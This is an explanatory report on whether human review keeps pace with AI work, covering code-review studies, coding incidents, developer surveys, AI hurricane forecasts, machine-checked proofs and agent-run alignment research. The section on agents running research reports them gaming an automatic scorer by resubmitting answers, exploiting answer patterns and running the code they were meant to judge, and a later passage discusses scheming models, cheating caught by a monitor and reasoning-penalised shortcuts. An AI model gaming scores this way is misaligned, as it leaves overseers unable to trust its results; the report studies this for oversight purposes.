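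*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and 1,380 similar projects that did not. The researchers used a program that scans code for suspicious patterns and scores how hard it is to follow, giving higher scores to code that, for example, nests one condition inside another. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used the same approach for agents that submit whole pull requests, and separated projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent from those that already used an AI code editor.

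| Projects | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 806 that adopted Cursor | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| 401 that adopted agents as their first AI tool | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| 117 that adopted agents after an AI editor | −6% (not significant) | +19% (not significant) | +43% |

The gain in speed from Cursor came almost entirely in the first two months, but the extra warnings and complexity persisted. Projects whose complexity rose also tended to add less code later.

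Larger programs contain more warnings, and much of the rise among Cursor users came from the extra code. In a second analysis that accounted for project growth, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. That is much less than the earlier 42%, but it is better evidence that the code itself had become harder to follow.

The estimates for agents are less certain. In projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher than expected two months before an agent's first pull request, so something else must have caused at least part of the rise. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Both studies also end in 2025, and newer models may write simpler code.

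How a team uses its agents may matter as much as whether it uses them. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data on agents and checked whether each project kept shared files that configure its AI tools, such as written coding rules. Among projects for which an agent was the first AI tool, those with and without such files both sped up, but complexity rose by 27% in projects with the files and by 53% in projects without them. Teams that write rules for agents are probably more disciplined in general, so adding a file would not necessarily halve the rise in complexity.

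None of these three studies measured review or counted actual defects. A warning may be a false alarm, and a reviewer may have noticed the extra complexity and accepted it for the sake of a useful feature. But the code became harder to follow despite whatever review these projects did, which makes the next reviewer's job harder. An earlier study by Xu and co-authors, cited by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, found that AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet projects' standards, and that most of this work fell to experienced core developers. These developers are also the hardest reviewers for a project to replace.

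### Failures that got past review

Investigations of particular failures can show how a reviewer missed a fault. In 2025 sketch.dev, a maker of AI coding tools, had an outage after a language model moved a block of code from one file to another. Schneier on Security's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) explains that the model changed the word "break" to "continue" during the move. In code that repeats, "break" ends the repetition and "continue" starts the next round. The program should have recorded an error and stopped, but it kept repeating until the system crashed.

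A person had reviewed the change. According to the company's account, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle*, the team missed the altered word because it was too small a part of a large move. The usual review display shows a moved block as lines deleted from one file and lines added to another, so a reviewer has to compare two nearly identical copies word by word. People who cut and paste code rarely change a word in the middle, so reviewers have had little reason to check for it. A tool that compares moved blocks automatically would probably help more than asking reviewers to concentrate harder.

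The second case involved much more checking. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code meant to reduce computing costs when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program should have deleted Claude's older reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later step. Claude kept working while losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

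According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change that introduced a fault had passed several human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and use by the company's own staff. The fault arose because three parts of the system interacted, and it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

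This case shows that a change can have full review coverage and still contain a serious fault. It is not clearly a failure of AI-written code, because Anthropic did not say whether a person or Claude wrote the change. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the related code, the reviewer found the fault using Claude Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which change to examine. In ordinary use, the reviewer would have to find the fault among many sound changes without raising too many false alarms.

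In a third case, nobody reviewed the code. Christopher Meiklejohn is building a social app called Zabriskie by telling AI agents what the app should do and trying out the result in a browser. The agents write the code, the tests and the audits. Meiklejohn recounts in *Local Reasoning* that the app collapsed in front of its largest crowd while its automatic health checks still reported no problems. Meiklejohn attributes this to a process in which nothing was responsible for adding up the total load. A page that makes 20 database requests works well for one visitor, but 1,000 visitors at once make 20,000 requests. Someone reading the code one function at a time could also have missed this, and a test with many simulated visitors would have been more likely to reveal it.

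Disputed incidents are much weaker evidence. Tech Brew's *a vibe check for ai coding* (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document linked a store outage to the company's AI coding assistant, and that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior developers. Amazon disputed the account of the new rule and blamed people, not AI, for other reported problems. Without a detailed public investigation, outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer missed anything.

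Published failures can't show how often review fails, because companies investigate only the faults they notice and publish only some of what they find. Code merged in June 2026 has also had only a few months to go wrong. The fault at sketch.dev was easy to notice because the system crashed. If a changed word in the refund program made it skip one customer in a thousand, the company might never investigate, and its records would show an approved change with no known defects.

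## What people say about how they check AI work

Review records show who approved a change, but not why one reviewer studied it and another glanced at it. Researchers can ask the reviewers, and their answers explain a good deal about how people decide what to check. But people can describe only the lapses they noticed.

### Stakes, time and trust

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users: four undergraduates, four graduate students and four professionals. They asked each person to recall times they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully. People said they checked less when little was at stake, they were in a hurry, the task didn't interest them or they trusted the AI. One described examining a system's work at first, deciding it was doing a good job, and then leaving it alone.

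Most of this is sensible, since careful checking takes time and isn't worth it for many tasks. Checking less after a run of good results is riskier, because a short run can't rule out occasional errors.

Some people stayed busy without evaluating anything. One said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if they mostly answered "yes" or "no" or asked it to fix whatever hadn't worked. Another checked a few functions but never read the code. Some knew they were cutting corners, and one called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. But another said that when they were really busy, they might not notice they were doing it.

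People often started checking again after they noticed a failure. One user, who found that an AI system had cited an article that did not exist, said the discovery "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things. But interviewers can hear only about errors that somebody found. If the article had existed but reported the opposite result, this user might not have noticed the error.

### Confidence in faulty work

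Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people who knew some Python a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's program contained a deliberately planted defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. In 43 of the 71 usable results (61%), they handed in the program with the defect still there. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

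In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the required check, but the extra checking often could not have exposed the fault. In one task, a program that was supposed to add up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a $40 charge followed by a $40 refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not. People produced evidence that showed the fault in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

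People were almost as confident in bad work as in good work. In the first half of the experiment, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. When people rated themselves as more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and run the program more often, and they were more likely to have caught the defect. But people who tended to give themselves high ratings did not check more than other people did. A manager can therefore learn much more by asking an engineer, "Did you check this more carefully than you usually do?" than by surveying how many engineers call themselves thorough.

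The experiment gives some support to the story about the missing article. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Those 11 cases came from six people, so they are weak evidence that vigilance fades so quickly. The 61% isn't a general rate, because the share of defects people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

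### Four shortcuts among experienced developers

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of the developers used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put more effort into reviewing the result and into preparation, such as writing standing instructions, agreeing on a plan with the agent and splitting the job into small pieces.

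Developers relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's work. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and checked the plan instead of the code. They assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests. They skimmed summaries and file lists for anything odd. When the task was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent because they had no way to judge the work.

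One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they were no judge of Go. This developer could truthfully say in a survey that they review all AI-written code. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers matched. Matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because different models make many of the same errors.

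Other developers were stricter. One approved every line, because colleagues rely on the author of a change to know exactly how it works. When an agent fixes one fault, it may also change something else, so some developers felt they had to review everything again after each fix. Reviewing a 500-line change four times means reading 2,000 lines.

These developers used AI heavily, worked at well-resourced companies, and mostly delegated small tasks to models that are now old. The interviews show that some skilled people take such shortcuts, but not how many do.

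### Whether the design of agents weakens oversight

Mitchell and colleagues cite these interviews as evidence that people's ability to oversee AI is declining. Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so the later one is not independent support for the earlier one. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies in which people mistook fluent writing or the mere presence of citations for a sign of accuracy.

They go further and argue that supervising agents, as companies now design them, wears down the abilities that supervision requires. An agent asks for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. It also produces plans, tool calls and written reasoning faster than anyone can review them, while the user is trying to get their own work done. If developers then use approvals to train the next version, a tired user's quick approval counts as a success. The system may learn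 to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next user even less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues call this feedback loop "potential", and the evidence they cite concerns its separate links, such as users' preference for models that flatter them. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations by people who cannot review everything. A single round of interviews can't confirm that view, because it doesn't show whether the same developers used to check more carefully. But the effort they put into preparation suggests that they had moved some of their oversight earlier instead of just giving it up.

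One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The experiment with 36 programmers partly supports the objection. After participants saw how their first three programs had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the rise, but the result suggests that people can improve when somebody promptly tells them what they missed, though at work there is often nobody who can do this.

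### What the surveys measure

The best-known survey of programmers comes from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Its *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries. Of the respondents, 84% used AI tools or planned to, and 46% did not trust the accuracy of the output. Rowe (2025), in *Survey*, adds that 33% did trust it, down from 43% a year earlier.

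With so many responses, chance matters much less than who chose to respond. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, notes that the company recruited respondents mainly through its own channels, which favours its most engaged users. Suppose half of all programmers are keen users of the site, and 30% of them trust AI, compared with 60% of the rest. Then 45% of all programmers trust AI. But if nine in ten respondents are keen users, the survey result will be 33%, however many people respond.

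Comparisons with 2026 are difficult too because, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, that year's survey reworded its question about using AI and no longer asked whether respondents were developers by profession. Programmers who distrust AI code may also ship it without checking it, so distrust is not a measure of checking.

Other surveys from 2026 produced more alarming headlines. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report that four in five organisations had suffered outages because of AI-written code. The failure rate per change could still be low. If an organisation releases 1,600 AI-written changes and each has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage is about 80%.

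*The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nearly all security chiefs in one survey were worried, and that a third still relied on manual code review before launch. The article's tags name Salt Security, which sells security software and probably sponsored the survey. The company benefits if the results alarm potential customers. *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that only 30% of development teams had full governance of AI coding in place. These figures don't measure how much AI-written code people ship unread, because a team without formal rules may read everything, and a team that relies on automated checks may still read its most sensitive code.

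### Testimony from inside AI companies

Some of the frankest accounts come from people who build the models. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI for almost five years, wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (Selsam, 2026) that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues quote a later sentence from the statement, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who said that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another had produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

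Karel D'Oosterlinck, also at OpenAI, described an agent that reads colleagues' discussions, borrows useful changes from their experiments and chooses the settings for a new experiment. D'Oosterlinck said these were decisions "I couldn't possibly make without much more effort" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who created Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption in July 2026 and placed the company on the third step, where people step in only when something looks wrong. On the fourth step, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them.

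OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told MIT Technology Review that AI could now code experiments in a weekend that used to take a week. But he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing", The Decoder reports.

These statements come from a handful of people who chose to speak, so they can't show how common the habit is. Selsam was warning about catastrophic risk and Cherny promotes a product that writes code, so each had a reason to emphasise how much people now delegate. Still, Selsam's admission is more believable because it doesn't flatter Selsam or OpenAI.

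The testimony partly matches the behavioural records. Changes in public projects have become longer and receive fewer comments, as one would expect if people read less closely. But OpenAI's records show that researchers still often step in during longer tasks. These findings are compatible because a researcher can notice a strange graph and redirect the agent without opening the code. Neither the testimony nor the records show how many faults the researchers missed.

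### The case for giving up line-by-line reading

Some professionals think that reading every line is no longer the right standard. Addy Osmani, a software engineer who once advised people to review every line of generated code, withdrew that advice in September 2026. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) argues that every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that careful human reading is only one way to review it. Osmani discloses that he helps build a tool that writes code.

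Osmani says Anthropic's engineers now merge so much more code that nobody reads all of it carefully. Automated review can do some of the reviewing. Osmani notes that Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of their automated reviewer's findings as incorrect, though an engineer who accepts a wrong finding without checking it wouldn't mark it as incorrect.

Osmani doesn't think machines can simply replace reviewers. In Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study, developers at Microsoft said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only 14% of the 570 comments classified were about defects. In other comments, reviewers taught colleagues something, shared context or suggested a better approach. A team that automates the search for bugs still needs another way to do these things.

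Osmani thinks how much work a team can delegate to AI depends on the cost of checking work that nobody has read and the cost of undoing a failure that the checks miss. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious fault, and a careful reading costs $1,000 and catches half of these faults. If a fault in the colour of a button costs $500 to fix, reading that change saves $12.50 on average, which is less than the reading costs. If a fault in the refund program costs $200,000, reading saves $5,000 on average, which is more than it costs.

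This rule is better than reading everything badly, but it depends on the owner knowing which changes are dangerous. The change that caused the sketch.dev outage, for example, looked like a routine move of code. The flight-simulator experiment on accountability suggests that naming an owner may not make that person more careful. An owner who feels sure that a change is fine may also be no more reliable than the programmers who rated their faulty work 4 or 5 out of 5. A team could test its owners' judgement by having someone else closely read a random sample of the changes they considered safe.

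## Science: where errors surface and where they do not

How far people can judge AI-assisted science by its results depends on how errors come to light in each field. A weather forecaster only has to wait a few days to see whether a forecast was right, while a software team may need a second, closer review to learn whether a change was safe. Errors in other sciences can stay hidden for decades. In AI safety research, waiting for an error to show could be disastrous.

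### Hurricane forecasts

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center predicts each storm's position and strongest winds at eight times over the next five days. It later compares these forecasts with what the storm did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecast's *skill* as the percentage by which it reduces the error of a simple baseline, which relies on the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. If the baseline misses by 400 miles and the forecast by 100, the skill is 75%. The center scores the forecast it first issued, even if it published a special update soon afterwards, so forecasters can't improve their record by revising a forecast.

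These scores let people rank a model they don't understand. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms, whereas traditional models solve the equations of physics. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the hurricane expert Michael Lowry said of AI models, "We don't know why they might get a forecast right." Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) also calls it an open question how the model produces such accurate forecasts from data 100 times coarser than traditional models use.

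In 2025 the model slightly beat the center's official forecasts of Atlantic storms' paths up to three days ahead. Its lead grew in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by 6 September it was beating the official path forecasts by as much as 30% five days ahead. On storm strength, it was about level with the official forecasts, and a weighted blend of several models did best.

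Hurricane Isaias hit Destin, Florida, in October. Only a week later, Lowry (2026) published a ranking of the forecast models in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. Three days before landfall, Google DeepMind's model predicted the time to within a few hours and came closest to the right place. The main physics-based models put landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

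Quick scoring also exposes bad models. The European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storms' paths well in 2025, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than the simple baseline. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut this error to a third of its earlier size in tests on the 2025 storms.

Forecasters still needed a season to learn how far to trust Google DeepMind's hurricane model. Norcross recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of 2025 nobody knew how much weight to give it. The National Hurricane Center added it to some of its model blends in 2026, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). A season provides less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but they covered only about 13 storms, and a model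 that misjudges a storm in the morning will probably still misjudge it that afternoon.

Forecasts of rare events are harder to score. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes studies that reached opposite conclusions. In one, AI models were worse than physics-based models at predicting record heat, cold and wind. In another, they were slightly better at predicting the most extreme 5% of heat and wind.

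Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers score forecasts. Many AI models are trained to minimise squared error, which leads them to predict an average. If a storm has a 90% chance of 60 mph winds and a 10% chance of 160 mph winds, the best single forecast by this measure is 70 mph, which gives no hint of the danger. A model that gives a probability for each outcome avoids this problem. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) scored forecasts by their probabilities and found that AI models did better even on record heat, but it includes the caveat that there may be too few tropical cyclones and extreme rainstorms to judge models on them. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI models on 178 cyclones and found several improvements over earlier forecasts.

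People also have to decide what to score. For Hurricane Lowell in September, Google DeepMind's model had much smaller errors than its nearest competitor, but at first its predicted path jumped around far more than the official forecast's did. The center deliberately gives up some accuracy for steadier forecasts, because officials can't order and cancel an evacuation every six hours. Ranking forecasts by average error alone would penalize that choice.

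### Mathematics that a computer has checked

Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof as code in a language called Lean. A small program at Lean's core, the *kernel*, then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved or assumed. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the assumptions, no matter how strange the argument is or who found it.

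The most famous example so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and sent each other almost 5 million messages. Another AI model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Nobody has to read the messages to trust the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can run the check without taking the company's word for the mathematics.

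People must still check that the formal statement matches what they meant. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for this problem, accepts a proof of any one of four statements. OpenAI proved the two that allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Someone who thought the result covered a fluid with no outside force would be wrong, and running the checker again would not reveal the mistake.

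A small slip can change what a formal statement means. If a mathematician writes n^(3/2) in Lean and Lean treats 3 and 2 as whole numbers, it rounds the division down to 1 and the expression becomes n. When n is 100, the intended value is 1,000 but the formal value is 100. Lean's kernel will still accept a correct proof of the statement, even though the statement is about the wrong quantity.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* looked for such faults in five widely used collections of Lean problems for testing AI. Automatic checks flagged 4,833 possible faults, and a computer confirmed 398 of them. Some of the formal statements were false. Others were true only because nothing could meet their conditions, as with the claim that every odd number divisible by 4 is prime.

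Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking its proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and a person reading 300 lines an hour would need more than 43,000 hours to read it. The theorem fits in a sentence: if n is a whole number above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Software that checks proofs can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that let the proof checker Lean accept a bogus proof.

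AI has made it much easier to write proofs that a machine can check. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, notes that this was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that formal proofs become more important as AI-written arguments outgrow what experts can review informally, because people then have to check only the statement. For pure mathematics, this is a strong answer to the worry that human evaluation will fall behind.

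Checking a proof with Lean helps less if the aim is to understand why a theorem is true. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used AI to prove a related result about fluids without friction. Lean had verified their proof by 22 August, but Buckmaster called the first AI-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read". A mathematician who understands a proof can see which conditions matter and where else the idea might work, and Lean's verification doesn't show either of these.

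Five days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao used this problem to illustrate the danger. According to the summary in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), Tao described a company that solves the problem by running a huge search in private and adds almost nothing to mathematics. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes a similar warning that such AI is like machines that lift the weights for people at the gym.

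Tao's scenario only partly came true. OpenAI published a conventional paper as well as the Lean code. The strategy came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it over several years, so specialists already understood the broad idea. If agents start to devise the strategies too, mathematicians could know that many more theorems are true while becoming worse at judging which problems to work on next.

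### Research that agents run themselves

Most research doesn't produce forecasts that can soon be compared with events, or proofs that a machine can check. The easiest way to test a published study is to run its code again on the same data. According to Anthropic, AI models' success rate on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of this task, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Rerunning the code can show that it doesn't produce the published result, but if the data were biased or the method was wrong, the second run will contain the same error.

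In April 2026 Anthropic had agents carry out a whole research project. They had to find ways for a weak AI model to train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers chose this problem because it has a clear score, the *performance gap recovered*:

(trained model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak model's score)

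For example, suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the stronger one would get 80% if trained on correct answers. If the stronger model gets 75% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is unequal because the agents worked many more hours, but the result shows that agents can make rapid progress when they can measure their own success.

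The result held up less well elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, performance rose by only half a point, which could be due to chance.

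Anthropic's summary calls the method in that last trial the agents' most effective, but the technical account describes it as one of their best, with a score of 0.78 in the original experiment. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have had a full-scale test. Anthropic also notes that it tried only one idea and used simple scoring, so another method might have worked.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to an automatic scorer as often as they liked. An agent could change one answer, resubmit, and compare the two scores to learn which version was right. On mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge.

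The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on separate data didn't always help either. Some tricks on the mathematics and coding tasks also worked on harder or newer problems, because those problems contained the same patterns.

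Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, and it recommends that people inspect agents' methods as well as their results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they could understand and verify the agents' solutions in far less time than it would have taken to devise them. Inspecting methods was therefore still practical, at least for these agents.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a larger experiment in which agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a monitor, read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. This figure is a minimum, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, since the agents still tend to reveal such attempts in their written reasoning, but warns that future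 models might not. In Google's training accident, a penalty on written reasoning had already led a model to take more shortcuts without mentioning them.

### When researchers can't safely test the answer

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Its hardest question is how a very capable model would act if it had the chance to do serious harm. Researchers can't safely test this directly, so they run substitute tests, such as simulated situations or measures of honesty, and judge how far the results apply to the real case.

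Bowkis and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. The agents produce studies, which people or agents combine to estimate the probability that the next model is *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases the model and uses it to assess its successor. A mistaken estimate could therefore put a dangerous model in charge of the research meant to detect such models.

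Bowkis and colleagues argue that such estimates could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming. People are poor judges of what substitute tests reveal, and agents that learn from human judgements will repeat their errors. The paper gives five reasons why errors may be harder to find in agents' research than in people's:

- Training on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers miss, which is the selection effect described earlier.
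- Agents make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, for example, which would tell the model under examination that it was taking a test.
- Agents with the same training and internal parameters are more likely to make the same mistakes, so their studies can all be wrong together.
- Agents can produce so many studies that nobody can work out which ones depend on one another.
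- Arguments about very capable models may use concepts that people can't follow.

Some of these reasons have more support than others. Experiments with other tasks have shown that models share errors and that people often accept persuasive wrong answers. The claim about incomprehensible arguments is still a prediction. Anthropic's researchers could understand their agents' methods, although they called some of the ideas alien and expect later ones to be harder to understand if training rewards only results.

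Correct studies can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten studies find no sign of it, and each finding is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, each one halves the odds of scheming, so together they reduce the odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 4,096, a probability of about 0.02%. But all ten might rely on the same theory of what drives the model's behaviour. If they therefore provide only as much evidence as one study, the probability is 11%. A developer who treated them as independent would then have an estimate more than 400 times too low, even if every study's result was reported accurately.

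People who read only the most important studies still depend on an agent's judgement if the agent chooses which studies those are.

### Whether science would correct itself

Human scientists also make shared mistakes, but science has still progressed because later experiments can expose them. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for it in an 1887 experiment and found no sign of it, and Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity removed the need for it in 1905.

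Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but argue that correction works well only where ideas are easy to test, and they contrast physics with psychology. In 2015 a large group of researchers reported repeating 100 psychology studies. Of the originals, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Reviewers had approved the originals, and most had stood for years. Human research is therefore not a very high standard for AI to meet. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether agents' research contains more undetected errors than people's.

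Alignment research does get some feedback. Developers release models, notice misbehaviour and correct it, and according to the paper, misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. Anthropic's August experiment is also encouraging, because the agents' best methods worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models several times larger. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals by six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after a test, so the difference is partly due to the feedback the agents received.

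But Anthropic acknowledges its tests are only substitutes for real misbehaviour. Some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to include, and the company did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The reply from the history of science is convincing for failures people can see and undo. It doesn't cover a model that behaves well in every test and causes irreversible harm after release, because nobody would have the chance to run another experiment.

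### Speed, cost and independence

Fast feedback is useful only if the system being judged can't influence it. A hurricane's path doesn't depend on how the forecasts are scored, and a forecaster can't submit a thousand predictions for the same storm and keep the best. Anthropic's agents got feedback more quickly and easily than any weather forecaster, but they could query the scorer repeatedly and work out the answers from its scores. Testing the agents on tasks they had never seen, chosen by someone who knew their methods, would have been slower but more informative.

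Errors can surface more readily in a field when checking takes less work. Mathematicians could have demanded formal proofs for decades, but few did because producing them was so slow. AI has now made them practical for major results. Something similar could happen in laboratory science if automation makes experiments cheap to repeat. Automation would help much less with questions that take years to answer, such as whether a drug prevents dementia, or with the alignment of models too dangerous to test.

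Faster research also makes slow feedback a bigger problem. If a laboratory reports one finding a month and each takes a year to confirm, about 12 findings are awaiting confirmation at any time. If agents produce one finding a day and confirmation still takes a year, about 365 are waiting. Researchers who build on recent work will then rely on far more unconfirmed results, and one early error can affect hundreds of later studies before anyone discovers it.

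## Measuring whether human evaluation keeps pace

An organization cannot tell whether its people are falling behind just by counting unchecked work, such as unconfirmed laboratory findings or software changes that nobody has read. Some of that work needs little checking, and reviewers may find little in the work they do check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that together could give a fuller picture. The paper is about companies that use AI in their own research and development (R&D), but much of its framework applies to any delegated work.

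### The oversight gap

In this framework, people have *oversight* of work if they understand how it proceeds and use that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing code for errors. The *oversight gap* is the difference between how much oversight the work needs (*oversight demand*) and how much people exercise (*oversight achieved*).

If the company with the refund program asks its agents for four times as many changes and its engineers review no more than before, demand rises and the gap widens. The gap also widens if the number of changes stays the same but the agents move from changing button colours to changing how payments are handled, where mistakes do more harm. It narrows if the agents make fewer mistakes.

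Chan and colleagues distinguish *oversight capacity*, the ability to check work, from the checking that takes place, because a company can employ skilled reviewers and still check very little if it wants them to build new features instead. When too little is checked because managers prefer speed, hiring more reviewers won't solve the problem.

AI can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, other AI systems can monitor them continuously, and researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to review. Chan and colleagues compare this to the switch to higher-level programming languages. Programmers using these languages seldom look at the instructions the processor runs, yet they can build more complex programs that still behave roughly as intended. So people can stop reading part of the work without losing control of it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because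 a compiler translates decisions the programmer has already made, while an agent makes many decisions itself.

Nobody can express the gap as a single number because people disagree about how much oversight is worthwhile. Chan and colleagues therefore look at whether demand for oversight is rising or falling instead of trying to estimate its level.

### Looking back at defects

The most direct of their 14 measures is a *retrospective*, in which a company traces what happened to a random sample of AI-produced work. For each item, the company records whether a person reviewed it, how closely, and how much AI helped with the review. It also records any defects found, how severe they were, and whether they were found during review, between review and release, or after release.

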